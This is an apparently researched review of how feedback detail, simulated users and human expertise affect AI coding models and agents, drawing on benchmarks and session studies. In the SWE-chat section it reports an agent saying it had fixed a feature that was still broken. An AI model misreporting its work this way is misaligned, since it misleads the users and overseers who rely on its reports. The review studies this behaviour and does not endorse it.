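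In *MINT*, GPT-3.5 solved 40 of the 136 programming problems without comments, 53 with comments from GPT-4, and 65 when GPT-4 could see the reference solution while writing them. Seeing the solution therefore accounted for 12 of the 25 additional problems solved. If the proportion were similar in *ConvCodeWorld*, about half of the expert's advantage would come from having the answer. This is only a rough guide, because the problems and models were different and the *MINT* result rests on few problems.

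The commenter also had to be better than the code model in some way. GPT-4 solved 77 of the programming problems with its own comments, written without the reference solution, and 81 with no comments. But a model's skill at solving problems poorly predicted its skill at commenting. In one test over all 586 tasks, Wang and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the solver and varied the commenter. Comments from a version of GPT-3.5 that accepts longer texts lowered the success rate by 10.4 points, although that version was a slightly better solver. Comments from CodeLlama 34B Instruct, the worst solver among the seven commenters, raised it by 3.2 points.

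Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4's comments with human ones. Two people divided 113 unfinished attempts between them and wrote a comment on each. Two others then judged GPT-4's comment more helpful in 54.9% of cases and the human one in 8.8%, and rated the rest equal. They rated the two comments equally human-sounding in 69.9% of cases. When GPT-3.5 continued from each kind of comment, it succeeded on 37 of the 113 attempts (32.7%) with human comments and 38 (33.6%) with GPT-4's.

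The judges rated GPT-4's comments far more helpful, but the comments led to only one more solved task. Helpfulness ratings are therefore a weak substitute for measuring whether the program gets fixed.

The result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Olausson and colleagues, where repairs passed much more often with programmers' comments than with GPT-4's. The tasks explain part of the conflict. Only two of the eight task collections in *MINT* were about programming, and Wang and colleagues don't report the human comparison separately for those two. They also asked people to write as if chatting with ChatGPT, while Olausson and colleagues asked for an explanation of what was wrong and gave participants time to run the code and search online. GPT-4's feedback may therefore have been as useful as a person's quick remark but less useful than a programmer's careful diagnosis.

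### Novice, intermediate and expert dialogues in Talk2Code

*Talk2Code* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varies how people explain what they want, whereas the experiments above varied what people say about a faulty program. The benchmark contains 2,664 dialogues, totaling 14,396 turns, about algorithms and server-side programming. The same task has separate dialogues for novices (such as a product manager), intermediate users (such as a computer science student) and experts (such as a senior developer).

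People with programming experience wrote some of the dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and GPT-4o generated others. Each dialogue starts with a vague or partial request and adds details turn by turn. The writing guidelines called for simple language about goals from novices, step-by-step clarification from intermediate users, and short technical messages about performance and design from experts. The differences between the groups are therefore based on theories of how such people talk rather than on recordings of them.

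The benchmark uses the dialogues in two ways. In the first, the model reads a complete dialogue, without the final code, and writes the program. In the second, the model has to ask its own questions in a live conversation of up to ten turns with Llama 3.3 70B, which plays the user. Llama has access to the problem description and the reference answer regardless of the level of expertise it simulates. The table gives the share of programs that passed all tests, for models from 2024 and 2025 that are now well behind the best.

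| Model | Written dialogue: novice | Intermediate | Expert | Live conversation: novice | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 48% | 45% | 30% | 33% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 50% | 48% | 33% | 37% | 39% |
| o1-mini | 47% | 51% | 45% | 27% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3 235B | 43% | 51% | 45% | 24% | 26% | 27% |

With written dialogues, the models did best with intermediate users. Yang, Xie and colleagues suggest that novices' descriptions were too ambiguous for the models and experts' too detailed. But the guidelines could also explain the result, since step-by-step clarification may put more of the requirements into the text than an expert's brief messages do.

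In *Talk2Code*'s live conversations, models did slightly better with experts than with novices. The difference was between 0 and 6 points for ten of the eleven models in the main comparison. (The printed novice score for the eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4, looks like a misprint.) In *ConvCodeWorld*, the difference between novice and expert comments for GPT-4o was 31.5 points without tests and 16.6 with all tests. Only the expert could see the answer in *ConvCodeWorld*, while both could see it in *Talk2Code*. This may explain most of the difference in *ConvCodeWorld*, but the benchmarks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence.

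All four models in the table also did worse in live conversations than with written dialogues, whatever the user's level. In the live conversations, the simulated user could answer questions about the task, but the model had to ask the right ones. A user's expertise helps less if the model doesn't ask about the details that only an expert knows.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

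Han and colleagues ran a small check of how realistic their simulated expert was. Two people rated its comments and real messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The raters found 55% of the simulated comments helpful, compared with 35% of the real messages, and thought 25% of the simulated comments and 30% of the real messages sounded like a human expert. The researchers call the two comparable, but most comments in both groups did not sound like an expert's, and the ShareGPT users may not have been experts. The check didn't include the simulated novice.

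Larger studies in 2026 found clear differences between real and simulated users. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had 24 simulated users pursue the same goals as the real users in 5,000 coding conversations. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour.

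The study used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often real and simulated users fell into each group. The divergence is zero when the proportions match and rises as they differ. It was 0.028 between two sets of real users with similar goals. For the most realistic simulators, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, it was 0.246 and 0.248, nearly nine times as high. A simple classifier could tell real from simulated conversations at least 90% of the time.

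Mehri and colleagues looked more closely at the simulator based on Gemini. It was good at rejecting proposed solutions, asking for alternatives and pointing out errors, the behaviours that matter most for feedback on code. But it rarely produced the terse, commanding messages that real users send, and it added thanks, greetings and praise that they mostly leave out. The simulated expert in *ConvCodeWorld* has a similar problem. A busy programmer might have written one line about the scatter plot, but the simulated expert wrote five numbered points and a summary, including praise for parts that needed no change.

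Such differences can affect whether the task succeeds. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service problems to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with some.

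The simulators made the agent's work easier by giving more information at the start than people did and complaining less when something went wrong. GPT-4o, which plays both the novice and the expert in *ConvCodeWorld*, sent short messages in 1.0% of turns, compared with 29.0% for people, and polite messages in 49.0%, compared with 15.3%. Zhou and colleagues also instructed a simulator to behave more like the people they had observed. Some behaviours became more realistic, but its overall realism score fell. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to coding.

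For coding agents, the evidence is more mixed. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared pairs of coding sessions and had to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgements, which is not reliably different from guessing. This doesn't contradict the results of Mehri and colleagues, who studied different simulators and trained their classifier on thousands of examples. People who see only a few sessions can easily miss small differences, such as a simulated user thanking the agent slightly too often.

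For these experiments, it matters more that simulated users lead to the same success rates as real people than that they seem realistic. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* checks this with GPT-5.4, a much newer model than any in *ConvCodeWorld*. Its simulated users knew everything the real user was supposed to want. When real people tried the same method on a smaller selection of tasks, the final pass rate fell between the results for two different simulators. The simulations were roughly right in this case, but the result depended on the choice of simulator.

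Neither of the two large comparisons with real users separated people by programming skill. Zhou and colleagues recruited members of the public to play customers, and Mehri and colleagues treated all coding users as one group. It is therefore unclear whether models imitate novices and experts equally well. If they do not, the measured difference between novice and expert feedback will be wrong, even when the simulated users are fairly realistic on average.

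## How much detail helps, and what the model does with it

A good comment leads to correct code only if the model applies it properly. If someone comments "Drop zero and negatives before sorting" on the three-smallest-numbers function, the model could misread the comment, put the filter in the wrong place, or fix the sum but break another part of the program that had worked.

### A sentence, a paragraph or corrected code

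*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) compared four forms of feedback on ten code models from 2024, all now far behind the best. It used 400 problems from APPS, 70 from LiveCodeBench (which collects recent contest problems) and 75 from ClassEval (where the model writes a group of related functions).

To remove information from the problems, the researchers first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, shorten each description to about a sentence. In one problem, the task is to calculate how long a passenger in a given seat waits for lunch on a plane with two flight attendants. The original gives the serving speed and the order of rows and seats, but the short version omits some of these details.

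Claude 3.5 Sonnet then played the user, with access to the full question and a correct solution. For up to five rounds, the code model read the short question, its latest program and one comment, and wrote a new version. The comment took one of four forms:

- a sentence, such as a remark that the program serves the seats in the wrong order
- a paragraph, which might add that both attendants serve at once and that the program should first count complete blocks of four rows
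- corrected code, which identifies the faulty lines and gives replacements
- a rephrased question, about as long as the short one but with more of the missing details

The table shows the average share of tests that the programs passed. This score is more lenient than pass@1 because a program gets credit for passing some of its tests even if it fails others.

| What the model received | APPS | LiveCodeBench | ClassEval |
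|---|---|---|---|
| Full question, one attempt | 33.5% | 69.9% | 71.4% |
| Short question and its own criticism | 3.4% | 27.4% | 48.3% |
| Short question and a sentence | 27.1% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Short question and a paragraph | 38.1% | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| Short question and corrected code | 42.8% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Rephrased question | 28.9% | 18.3% | 69.3% |

Paragraph-long comments did better than one-sentence comments on all three datasets, by 11.0, 4.4 and 3.7 percentage points. Longer comments led to better programs partly because they had room for more of the requirements the researchers had removed. The benefit would probably be smaller for someone whose first request was already complete.

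The best form of feedback also depended on the model. On the harder APPS problems, Gemma 7B, the weakest model, passed 3.9% of tests with sentences, 8.4% with paragraphs and 29.9% with corrected code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 57.1% with sentences, 65.4% with paragraphs and 62.7% with corrected code. On LiveCodeBench it did worse with corrected code (73.5%) than with a sentence (83.2%). A weak model can copy a corrected line even when it can't work out the correction from a description. Someone else's version may only hinder a strong model, which can write the line itself.

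The weak models responded to comments, but their changes often had no effect on test results. Depending on the form of feedback, Gemma 7B changed an average of 212 to 300 characters per revision, yet only 1% to 9% of test results changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed a similar amount of text, 156 to 320 characters, and 21% to 31% of test results changed.

A failing test is another form of feedback. *FeedbackEval* (2025) compares tests and comments on faulty Python programs, again using models that have since been replaced. Models repaired 57.9% of programs after seeing test results, 62.9% after comments from a simulated expert, and 63.6% after a mixture of feedback. Detail is of little use if the person or model commenting doesn't know what is wrong. When a model wrote detailed suggestions from its own guesses, without test results or other solid evidence, they repaired only 48.8%.

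### Which models use feedback best

The ranking of the ten models changed once they received feedback. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B came first with full questions but fourth with short questions and paragraph feedback, while Gemma 2 27B rose from fifth to third. Pan and colleagues call such changes radical, but they look milder in their scores. With each of the other three forms of feedback, the same four models stayed on top. A test without feedback therefore identified the strong models fairly well but was a poor way to choose between close competitors.

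Current agents show a similar pattern. *UserSWE* (2026) tests agents in simulated conversations on 72 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 81.9% of the tasks by the eighth turn, more than any other agent, but ranked fourth after a deduction for the number of turns it needed.

### How much harm a confident wrong comment does

Pan and colleagues also looked at comments that misjudged whether the program was correct. These made up 4% to 23% of comments, depending on the form of feedback and the dataset. Programs often improved anyway, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs improved as often after mistaken sentences and paragraphs as after accurate ones.

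This was a mild test of mistaken feedback. A conversation ended as soon as a program passed every test, so nearly all of the mistaken comments must have approved a faulty program. Such a comment may still contain useful advice, and it doesn't direct the model to the wrong line.

Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong diagnoses in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*. They gave five models from early 2026 the same 538 faulty Python programs, once with a correct comment and once with a comment that confidently blamed the wrong part of the code. The researchers call the comments human-written but also print prompts for generating them, so a model may have drafted them. The table shows the share of repaired programs that passed every test.

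| Model | Correct comment | Confident wrong comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% |

Models scored 11 to 30 points lower with a wrong comment than with a correct one. The three models with downloadable weights (Kimi, GLM and Qwen) also scored lower with a wrong comment than with none.

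One program moves a walker around a grid. It crashes whenever the walker has to turn back, because it calls a function named `to_back` that is defined as `to_backt`. The wrong comment placed the fault in the code that handles right turns. Qwen3-Coder changed that code and left the name mismatch, and the program passed 5 of 99 tests. With the correct comment, it fixed the mismatch, but the program still passed only 30 tests, so even an accurate comment about one fault may not be enough.

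The models followed the advice in the wrong comments, even though they mostly answered, when the researchers asked them separately, that those comments had not identified the real cause. One possible reason is that the models did little or no reasoning before writing the code. More reasoning did not help in a follow-up test, but most models used up their token limit before writing any code, so the test gives little evidence about whether reasoning would help with a higher limit.

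Jaiswal and colleagues then gave the models several more wrong comments in a row, followed by five rounds in which the models tried to repair the programs using the results of failing tests. Most of the programs stayed broken. The researchers call this damage irrecoverable, but they had kept only the programs that the models had already failed to fix, which were probably the hardest. A real user could also go back to the version from before the bad advice.

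Coding agents can check a diagnosis before acting on it. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) covers 16,248 repair attempts by agents based on three 2026 models. In many of these attempts, the agent received fault locations suggested by automatic tools. Agents often still reached the relevant code when every suggestion was wrong. The suggestions, some right and some wrong, changed the success rate by between −4.5 and +0.4 percentage points.

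A wrong location therefore seems to harm an agent's results much less than a wrong diagnosis harmed the models' results in the experiment by Jaiswal and colleagues. But the tools only suggested places to look. An agent might respond quite differently if a senior engineer firmly told it to change the wrong function.

### When the model doesn't apply a correct comment

Models sometimes fail to use accurate comments too, as GPT-4 Turbo did with some of the graduate students' comments in *ELABORATION*.

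*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, but not programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama models, all since replaced, answered the questions. GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answers, commented on their wrong answers for up to ten rounds without revealing the solution.

More detailed feedback improved scores. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% when given explanations of its mistakes, 26.7 points more than when told only that its answer was wrong. But every model scored lower than it would have if it had used all the feedback, and most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. A model that classified Claude's remaining errors attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the dataset, to failure to apply clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice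 questions, models often chose options again after they had been ruled out.

Code may be easier in this respect, because a comment can describe the whole fix. But current coding agents still have trouble. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested 12 models on FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks in existing software projects. In one task, a simulated user of a drawing program wants the lines between shapes to follow when a shape moves. If they don't, the user reports that a line stayed in its old position. Of the task stages where an agent's first response failed, only 15.4% became fully correct within two such reports.

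Full correctness is a strict standard, since everything the user had requested so far had to work. Of the repairs that fixed the reported problem, 20.9% still left another requirement unmet. The reports described only what went wrong. Explaining the cause might have worked better, but the researchers did not test this.

Agents often failed to detect that their repairs hadn't worked. In 75.3% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent had not tested the feature the way a user would. For example, it might have tested one internal function while the running program still used the old code. A comment with the exact steps to reproduce the problem, such as "drag the left shape and watch the line", might help.

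### Everything at once or one thing at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into small pieces and revealed one per turn. On Python functions, 15 now-outdated models averaged 72% with the complete instruction, 66% with all the pieces listed in one message, and 51% with one piece at a time. The models tended to guess the missing details, write a full program too early, and keep relying on it even after new information showed it was wrong.

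Repeating all the information in a final message helped only partly. Across four kinds of task, including programming, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, compared with 93.0% when the model had the complete instruction from the start. After several corrections, starting a new session with one complete request may therefore work better than adding another comment.

Later work suggests that this weakness can be reduced. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap for small open models. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models misunderstand what the user wants rather than lack the ability to solve the problem. It also describes a method that reduces the drop.

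For larger tasks, the result was the opposite. Agents in FeatureLoop completed 40.3% of tasks when they received every requirement at the start, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when the simulated user also reported failures. Even GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, improved from 59.0% to 68.9% and then 72.1%.

Task size probably explains much of the difference. A model can write a short function in one go, so withholding details only makes it guess. A new feature in a large project takes many steps, and each further request gives the agent another full session. Results from older models suggested that several corrections in a single comment work less well than one, but neither study tested this.

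### Damage to code that already worked

Every revision can also break something. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models worked through eight turns of changing requirements on 542 tasks. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. The losses were concentrated in requests to handle errors or accept a wider range of inputs, which are small additions an experienced reviewer might well ask for.

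Some of those six models were small and old, but newer agents have the same problem. In FeatureLoop, 11.4% of the requirements that the code had once met failed a later check. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) found that agents could often carry out an instruction when starting from a correct version of the project, but failed when starting from their own earlier code. A clear comment can therefore fail because of mistakes the agent made several turns earlier.

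### Diminishing returns to detail

The best measurements of how much detail is enough concern the first request, not comments on a finished program. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) had one model write very detailed problem descriptions and another shorten them to fixed lengths. On the easy HumanEval problems, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, an older model, solved 28.0% without any description, 79.9% with 50 words, 86.0% with 100 and 92.1% with 200. The first 50 words added about 52 percentage points, and the next 150 added only about 12. With the full description, the share solved fell to 86.0%.

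More detail continued to help on harder problems that required parallel programming. The same model solved 48.3% of them without a description, 80.0% with 200 words and 96.7% with the full text. The last figure is inflated, because the researchers had rewritten 19 of the 60 descriptions after this model did poorly with them. The most useful details were the exact form of inputs and outputs, how to handle unusual cases, and a breakdown into steps.

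But more detail doesn't always help on hard problems. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that less detailed descriptions consistently improved results on LiveCodeBench. The two studies' results may differ because Zi and colleagues drew their extra detail from correct solutions, whereas an ordinary problem description can contain details that distract the model or suggest a poor method.

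A prompt's content seems to matter more than its length. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a study with human participants, found that explicit specifications were associated with fewer failures, and that neither the number nor the length of participants' prompts explained the difference.

Shi and colleagues tested current agents with two kinds of detail that an expert might add to a bug report. Exact fault locations reduced the tokens used for repair by up to 39.2%, and they helped more when the report gave few clues about where to look. An expert who only names the faulty file may therefore still save the agent some searching. Explaining the bug's cause could raise the success rate beyond what locations alone achieved.

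## What records of real coding sessions show

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the program and decided what the commenter could see. At work, people choose their own tasks, know things about them that nobody has written down, and can give up. Anthropic's June 2026 study covers about 400,000 sessions of this kind, run in Claude Code by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

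These users mostly decided what to do and left the agent to decide how. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take or what counts as finished. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

### How Anthropic measured expertise and success

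Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task. A user who writes "the totals look off, please fix" gives the agent little direction. The rating is higher if the user gives a precise rule and asks for a specific check, as in "Refunds belong in the month of the original sale; check March against the ledger." It rises further if the user then catches a refund that the agent has put in the wrong month, and falls if the agent keeps having to correct the user.

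The model also judged whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal. A session counted as a "verified success" if the model judged it successful and found at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved set of changes) that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if there was strong evidence of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

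| Measure | Novices | Users with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |
| Agent actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (expert) |
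| Words of agent output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 (expert) |

"Abandoned" means that the session failed and the agent wrote no code at all.

Verified success was about 13 percentage points higher at the intermediate rating than at the novice rating, and ratings above intermediate added at most 5 more. If expertise causes the difference, replacing a novice with someone competent at the task helps much more than replacing that competent person with a leading specialist.

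The agent took 2.4 times as many actions for experts as for novices and produced more than five times as much output, but much of that difference probably comes from experts using it for different work. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the task's value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output. More activity is not a benefit in itself, since long runs use more tokens.

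### Whether expertise causes the success

The expertise rating and the measure of success partly depend on the same actions. Suppose two people get the same correct payroll script. One asks the agent to run the tests and commit the result, while the other copies the script and closes the window. Asking for the tests raises the first person's expertise rating, and the passing tests and the commit also count as hard evidence of success. The second person gets a lower rating and no verified success for the same script.

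The looser measure, at least partial success, has less of this problem because it doesn't require tests or a commit. It still shows a clear gap, with 23% of novice sessions failing outright compared with 8% to 9% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. But a single model rated both expertise and success from the same text, and it may have rated people who write confidently too highly on both. Using the same text for both ratings can also make experts look less successful, because correcting the agent raises the expertise rating but counts as evidence of failure.

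Experts may also choose different tasks than novices. To reduce this problem, Anthropic compared success only between sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and whether the user had a software-related job. The value is a rough estimate of what a freelancer would charge, so tasks in the same price band can still differ greatly in difficulty. Anthropic also did not control for how well people write or how long they have used coding agents.

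Experts hit trouble less often than novices, but when they did, their tasks had on average about twice the estimated value of the tasks where novices hit trouble. Anthropic suggests that novices get stuck on routine problems and experts on hard ones. If so, experts recovered more often even though their problems were harder, and the gap in recovery rates may understate their advantage.

Anthropic also didn't observe what happened after the session, so it would miss a payroll script that passed its tests and satisfied its author but later paid someone the wrong amount. The study excludes automated use, which makes up a substantial share of activity.

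### Independent evidence from open-source developers

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from 589 developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, but the researchers are independent of Anthropic. They could also see which code the developers kept.

A model sorted the users by their behaviour in each session. The most common type, even in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and gives precise technical corrections. Other users made vague requests or changed their goal partway through. Users' types varied between sessions, and a user's most common type matched only about three quarters of that user's sessions. This supports rating expertise by task instead of by person.

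Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their messages. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users had to volunteer most of the guidance. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field. Another sent a screenshot of a feature that was still broken after the agent had reported fixing it. Corrections didn't always work. In one of the least successful sessions, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections.

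*SWE-chat* also tests how well models make this kind of judgement. Two researchers, working separately, agreed on the type of user in 71 of 90 sessions. They then settled on labels for 100 sessions and compared eleven models' answers with those labels. The best models matched 69. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic used for its ratings, matched 46, the fewest of all. Its success scores, however, were closer to the human scores than any other model's, although the two researchers agreed only moderately on those scores.

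These results suggest that the expertise ratings in Anthropic's study may contain many mistakes, though they don't give an error rate for it, because that study used a different scale and different instructions. Random mistakes would make the measured gap between novices and experts too small. If the model tended to call people experts when their sessions went well, the gap would be too large.

The success rates in *SWE-chat* are probably too high, because a session is never published if the developer discards everything the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and deserved a score of zero, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100. Novices in Anthropic's study abandoned troubled sessions most often, so public logs may omit their failures more than anyone else's. The developers in *SWE-chat* were also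 early users of a new logging tool, and 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own project.

Only 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit, and committed code can still have security weaknesses. A security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents wrote nearly all of the committed code, 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing, and 0.12 when people wrote everything. These counts are rough because a single scanner rule produced a third of the findings. Still, a session can count as a verified success in Anthropic's study even if its code contains a weakness that an experienced programmer might have noticed.

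### What beginning students leave out

Older studies of students show in more detail what novices get wrong, though *StudentEval* and the study that followed it used models that are now long outdated. *StudentEval* (2023) contains 1,749 descriptions of 48 small programming problems, written by 80 students who had each completed one programming course. Models easily solved these problems from experts' descriptions but often failed with the students' descriptions.

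In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) used these descriptions to find out why. One problem asks for the total of a grocery bill with tax. The students saw examples of correct results, but the model did not. In the first example, groceries costing 14.43 with 7% tax come to exactly 15.4401, but the expected answer is 15.44. One student correctly explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add the results and apply the tax, but the program failed until the student also told the model to shorten the answer to two decimal places.

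Another student's prompt left out the rounding and one other fact. The first revision made only a trivial change, and the second added detail about the grocery list, which the prompt already described well. The third supplied the other fact but not the rounding, and then the student gave up. Many other students reached the same point and succeeded by mentioning the rounding.

The researchers also tested whether the students simply lacked technical vocabulary. They replaced terms in the prompts, for instance "integers" with "whole numbers", and had two Llama models write programs from both versions. Most replacements had little effect. Some imprecise words made success less likely, but using more standard terms rarely made a failing prompt succeed. Prompts that lacked necessary information almost always failed.

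Today's agents could find the rounding problem by running the examples, but they can't test for a rule that only the user knows. An accountant may forget to mention that refunds belong in the month of the sale because every colleague already knows it. To guide an agent well, a user therefore has to know the rule and realise that the agent needs to be told.

### Junior and senior developers who direct agents

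Earlier AI tools often helped less experienced people most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews trials of autocomplete and chat assistants. In one study of customer support, productivity rose by 34% for novices and by 14% to 15% on average. In field experiments, software developers who were newer to their jobs gained more.

Agents may be different. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* summarises a study by Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, that covered tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Junior developers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions, while senior developers were more likely to accept the agent's edits. An increase of one standard deviation in experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate, which would mean 53% of edits instead of 50%, for example.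 According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, one standard deviation was 6.6 years, and the difference remained after Sarkar controlled for role, industry and seniority.

Developers can accept an edit that is incorrect. Schulz, whose article appears on Cursor's own website, suggests that experienced developers may guide the agent better, give it more clearly defined tasks, or feel more confident judging its code. More experienced developers planned more often before asking for code, which fits the first two explanations.

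*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) compares what "core" and "peripheral" developers on public projects did with finished code. It covers 9,427 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that agents had helped to write by August 2025. Core developers are the top fifth by past contributions to their project, and peripheral developers are the rest.

| Measure | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
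|---|---|---|
| Pull requests accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Accepted changes merged into the main version | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Accepted changes that a developer modified first | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged without any automatic checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Projects accepted pull requests from core and peripheral developers at almost the same rate. A higher share of core developers' changes ended up in the main version, but Cynthia and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect those developers' reputation. Core developers also focused their use of agents more on tests and documentation. The clearest difference is that peripheral developers were nearly twice as likely to merge changes without any automatic checks.

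Beginners often know that they are weak at checking code. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students after they had built software with agents. Of these, 61% believed they could write instructions that led to the result they wanted, but only 36% believed they could judge whether the code was correct.

In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), ten senior engineers described their work habits in interviews, and ten junior engineers tried to fix a web application that froze without an error message. The seniors said that in code they knew, they planned a change and gave the agent small pieces that they could easily review. The juniors worked similarly in familiar code, but in unfamiliar code some relied on the agent too much and others rejected all its suggestions. One junior stopped the agent after it made many irrelevant edits, then found that the fix took three lines. The seniors didn't attempt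 the same task, so the study can't show whether they would have fixed more bugs.

### Programming skill or domain expertise

Anthropic concludes that understanding the problem matters for success but training in coding does not. It bases the second claim on the small difference between occupations. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for others. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Managers scored slightly higher than software workers, but this may be because they more often tell the agent when they are satisfied.

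A person's occupation is a poor measure of programming skill. Many scientists and financial analysts write code, and people outside software who choose a coding agent may be unusually comfortable with computers. The model also had to infer occupation from the transcript, which it could do in only about 70% of sessions. Wrong inferences would make the groups look more alike than they are. The groups' tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

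Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, measured skills directly. They had 100 university students build small web applications with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The students could see and use the applications but never saw the code. They had to copy one sample application, extend another, and copy a third whose labels were meaningless, so they couldn't describe it with a familiar name like "meal planner". The platform showed students how many features of the sample they had tried, which reduced differences in how well they understood the goal.

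The students also took a short computer science test and wrote an essay explaining a technical concept. Computer science scores had a correlation of 0.39 with the quality of the finished applications, and essay grades had a correlation of 0.29 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Together, the two scores accounted for about 21% of the variation in quality, with computer science contributing about twice as much on its own as writing. After the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, the correlation was still 0.28 for computer science but fell to 0.19 for writing, which was no longer statistically significant.

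Programming knowledge therefore seems to help people direct an agent even when they can't read its code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science teaches people to break a problem into parts and gives them more precise vocabulary. Lucchetti and colleagues' results make vocabulary the less likely of these two explanations. Practice with AI doesn't seem to explain the advantage either, because students who used language models more often did slightly worse. But the study is correlational, and it doesn't show how complete beginners would do because every student had taken at least an introductory computer science course.

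In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage in the first version of a program. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe either with an agent that edited the code or with a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Both used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Students who knew more about web programming built more accurate games with the chatbot, but nearly everyone did well with the agent, whatever their background.

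The two studies probably disagree because they presented the task to students differently. Balepur and colleagues gave them a written list of requirements, and some students just pasted text into the agent. Thorgeirsson and colleagues made students work out the requirements from a running application and put them into words. An agent can replace much programming skill once someone has written down exactly what the program should do, but programming knowledge may still help in writing that description.

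In both groups of the tic-tac-toe study, students with more web programming knowledge also answered more questions about their own code correctly. Students who used the agent understood their code less well overall than the other group, and most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the game without the agent. Someone who doesn't understand the code can still report that the wrong player won, but is less able to say where the fault is or how to fix it.

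Other evidence suggests that knowledge of the particular project also matters. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites observations of 19 developers using Cursor, whose main obstacle was the agent's lack of project-specific knowledge. Supplying that knowledge improved success. This fits Anthropic's conclusion better than it fits the idea that skilled programmers have a general advantage, although the people who knew the projects were also programmers.

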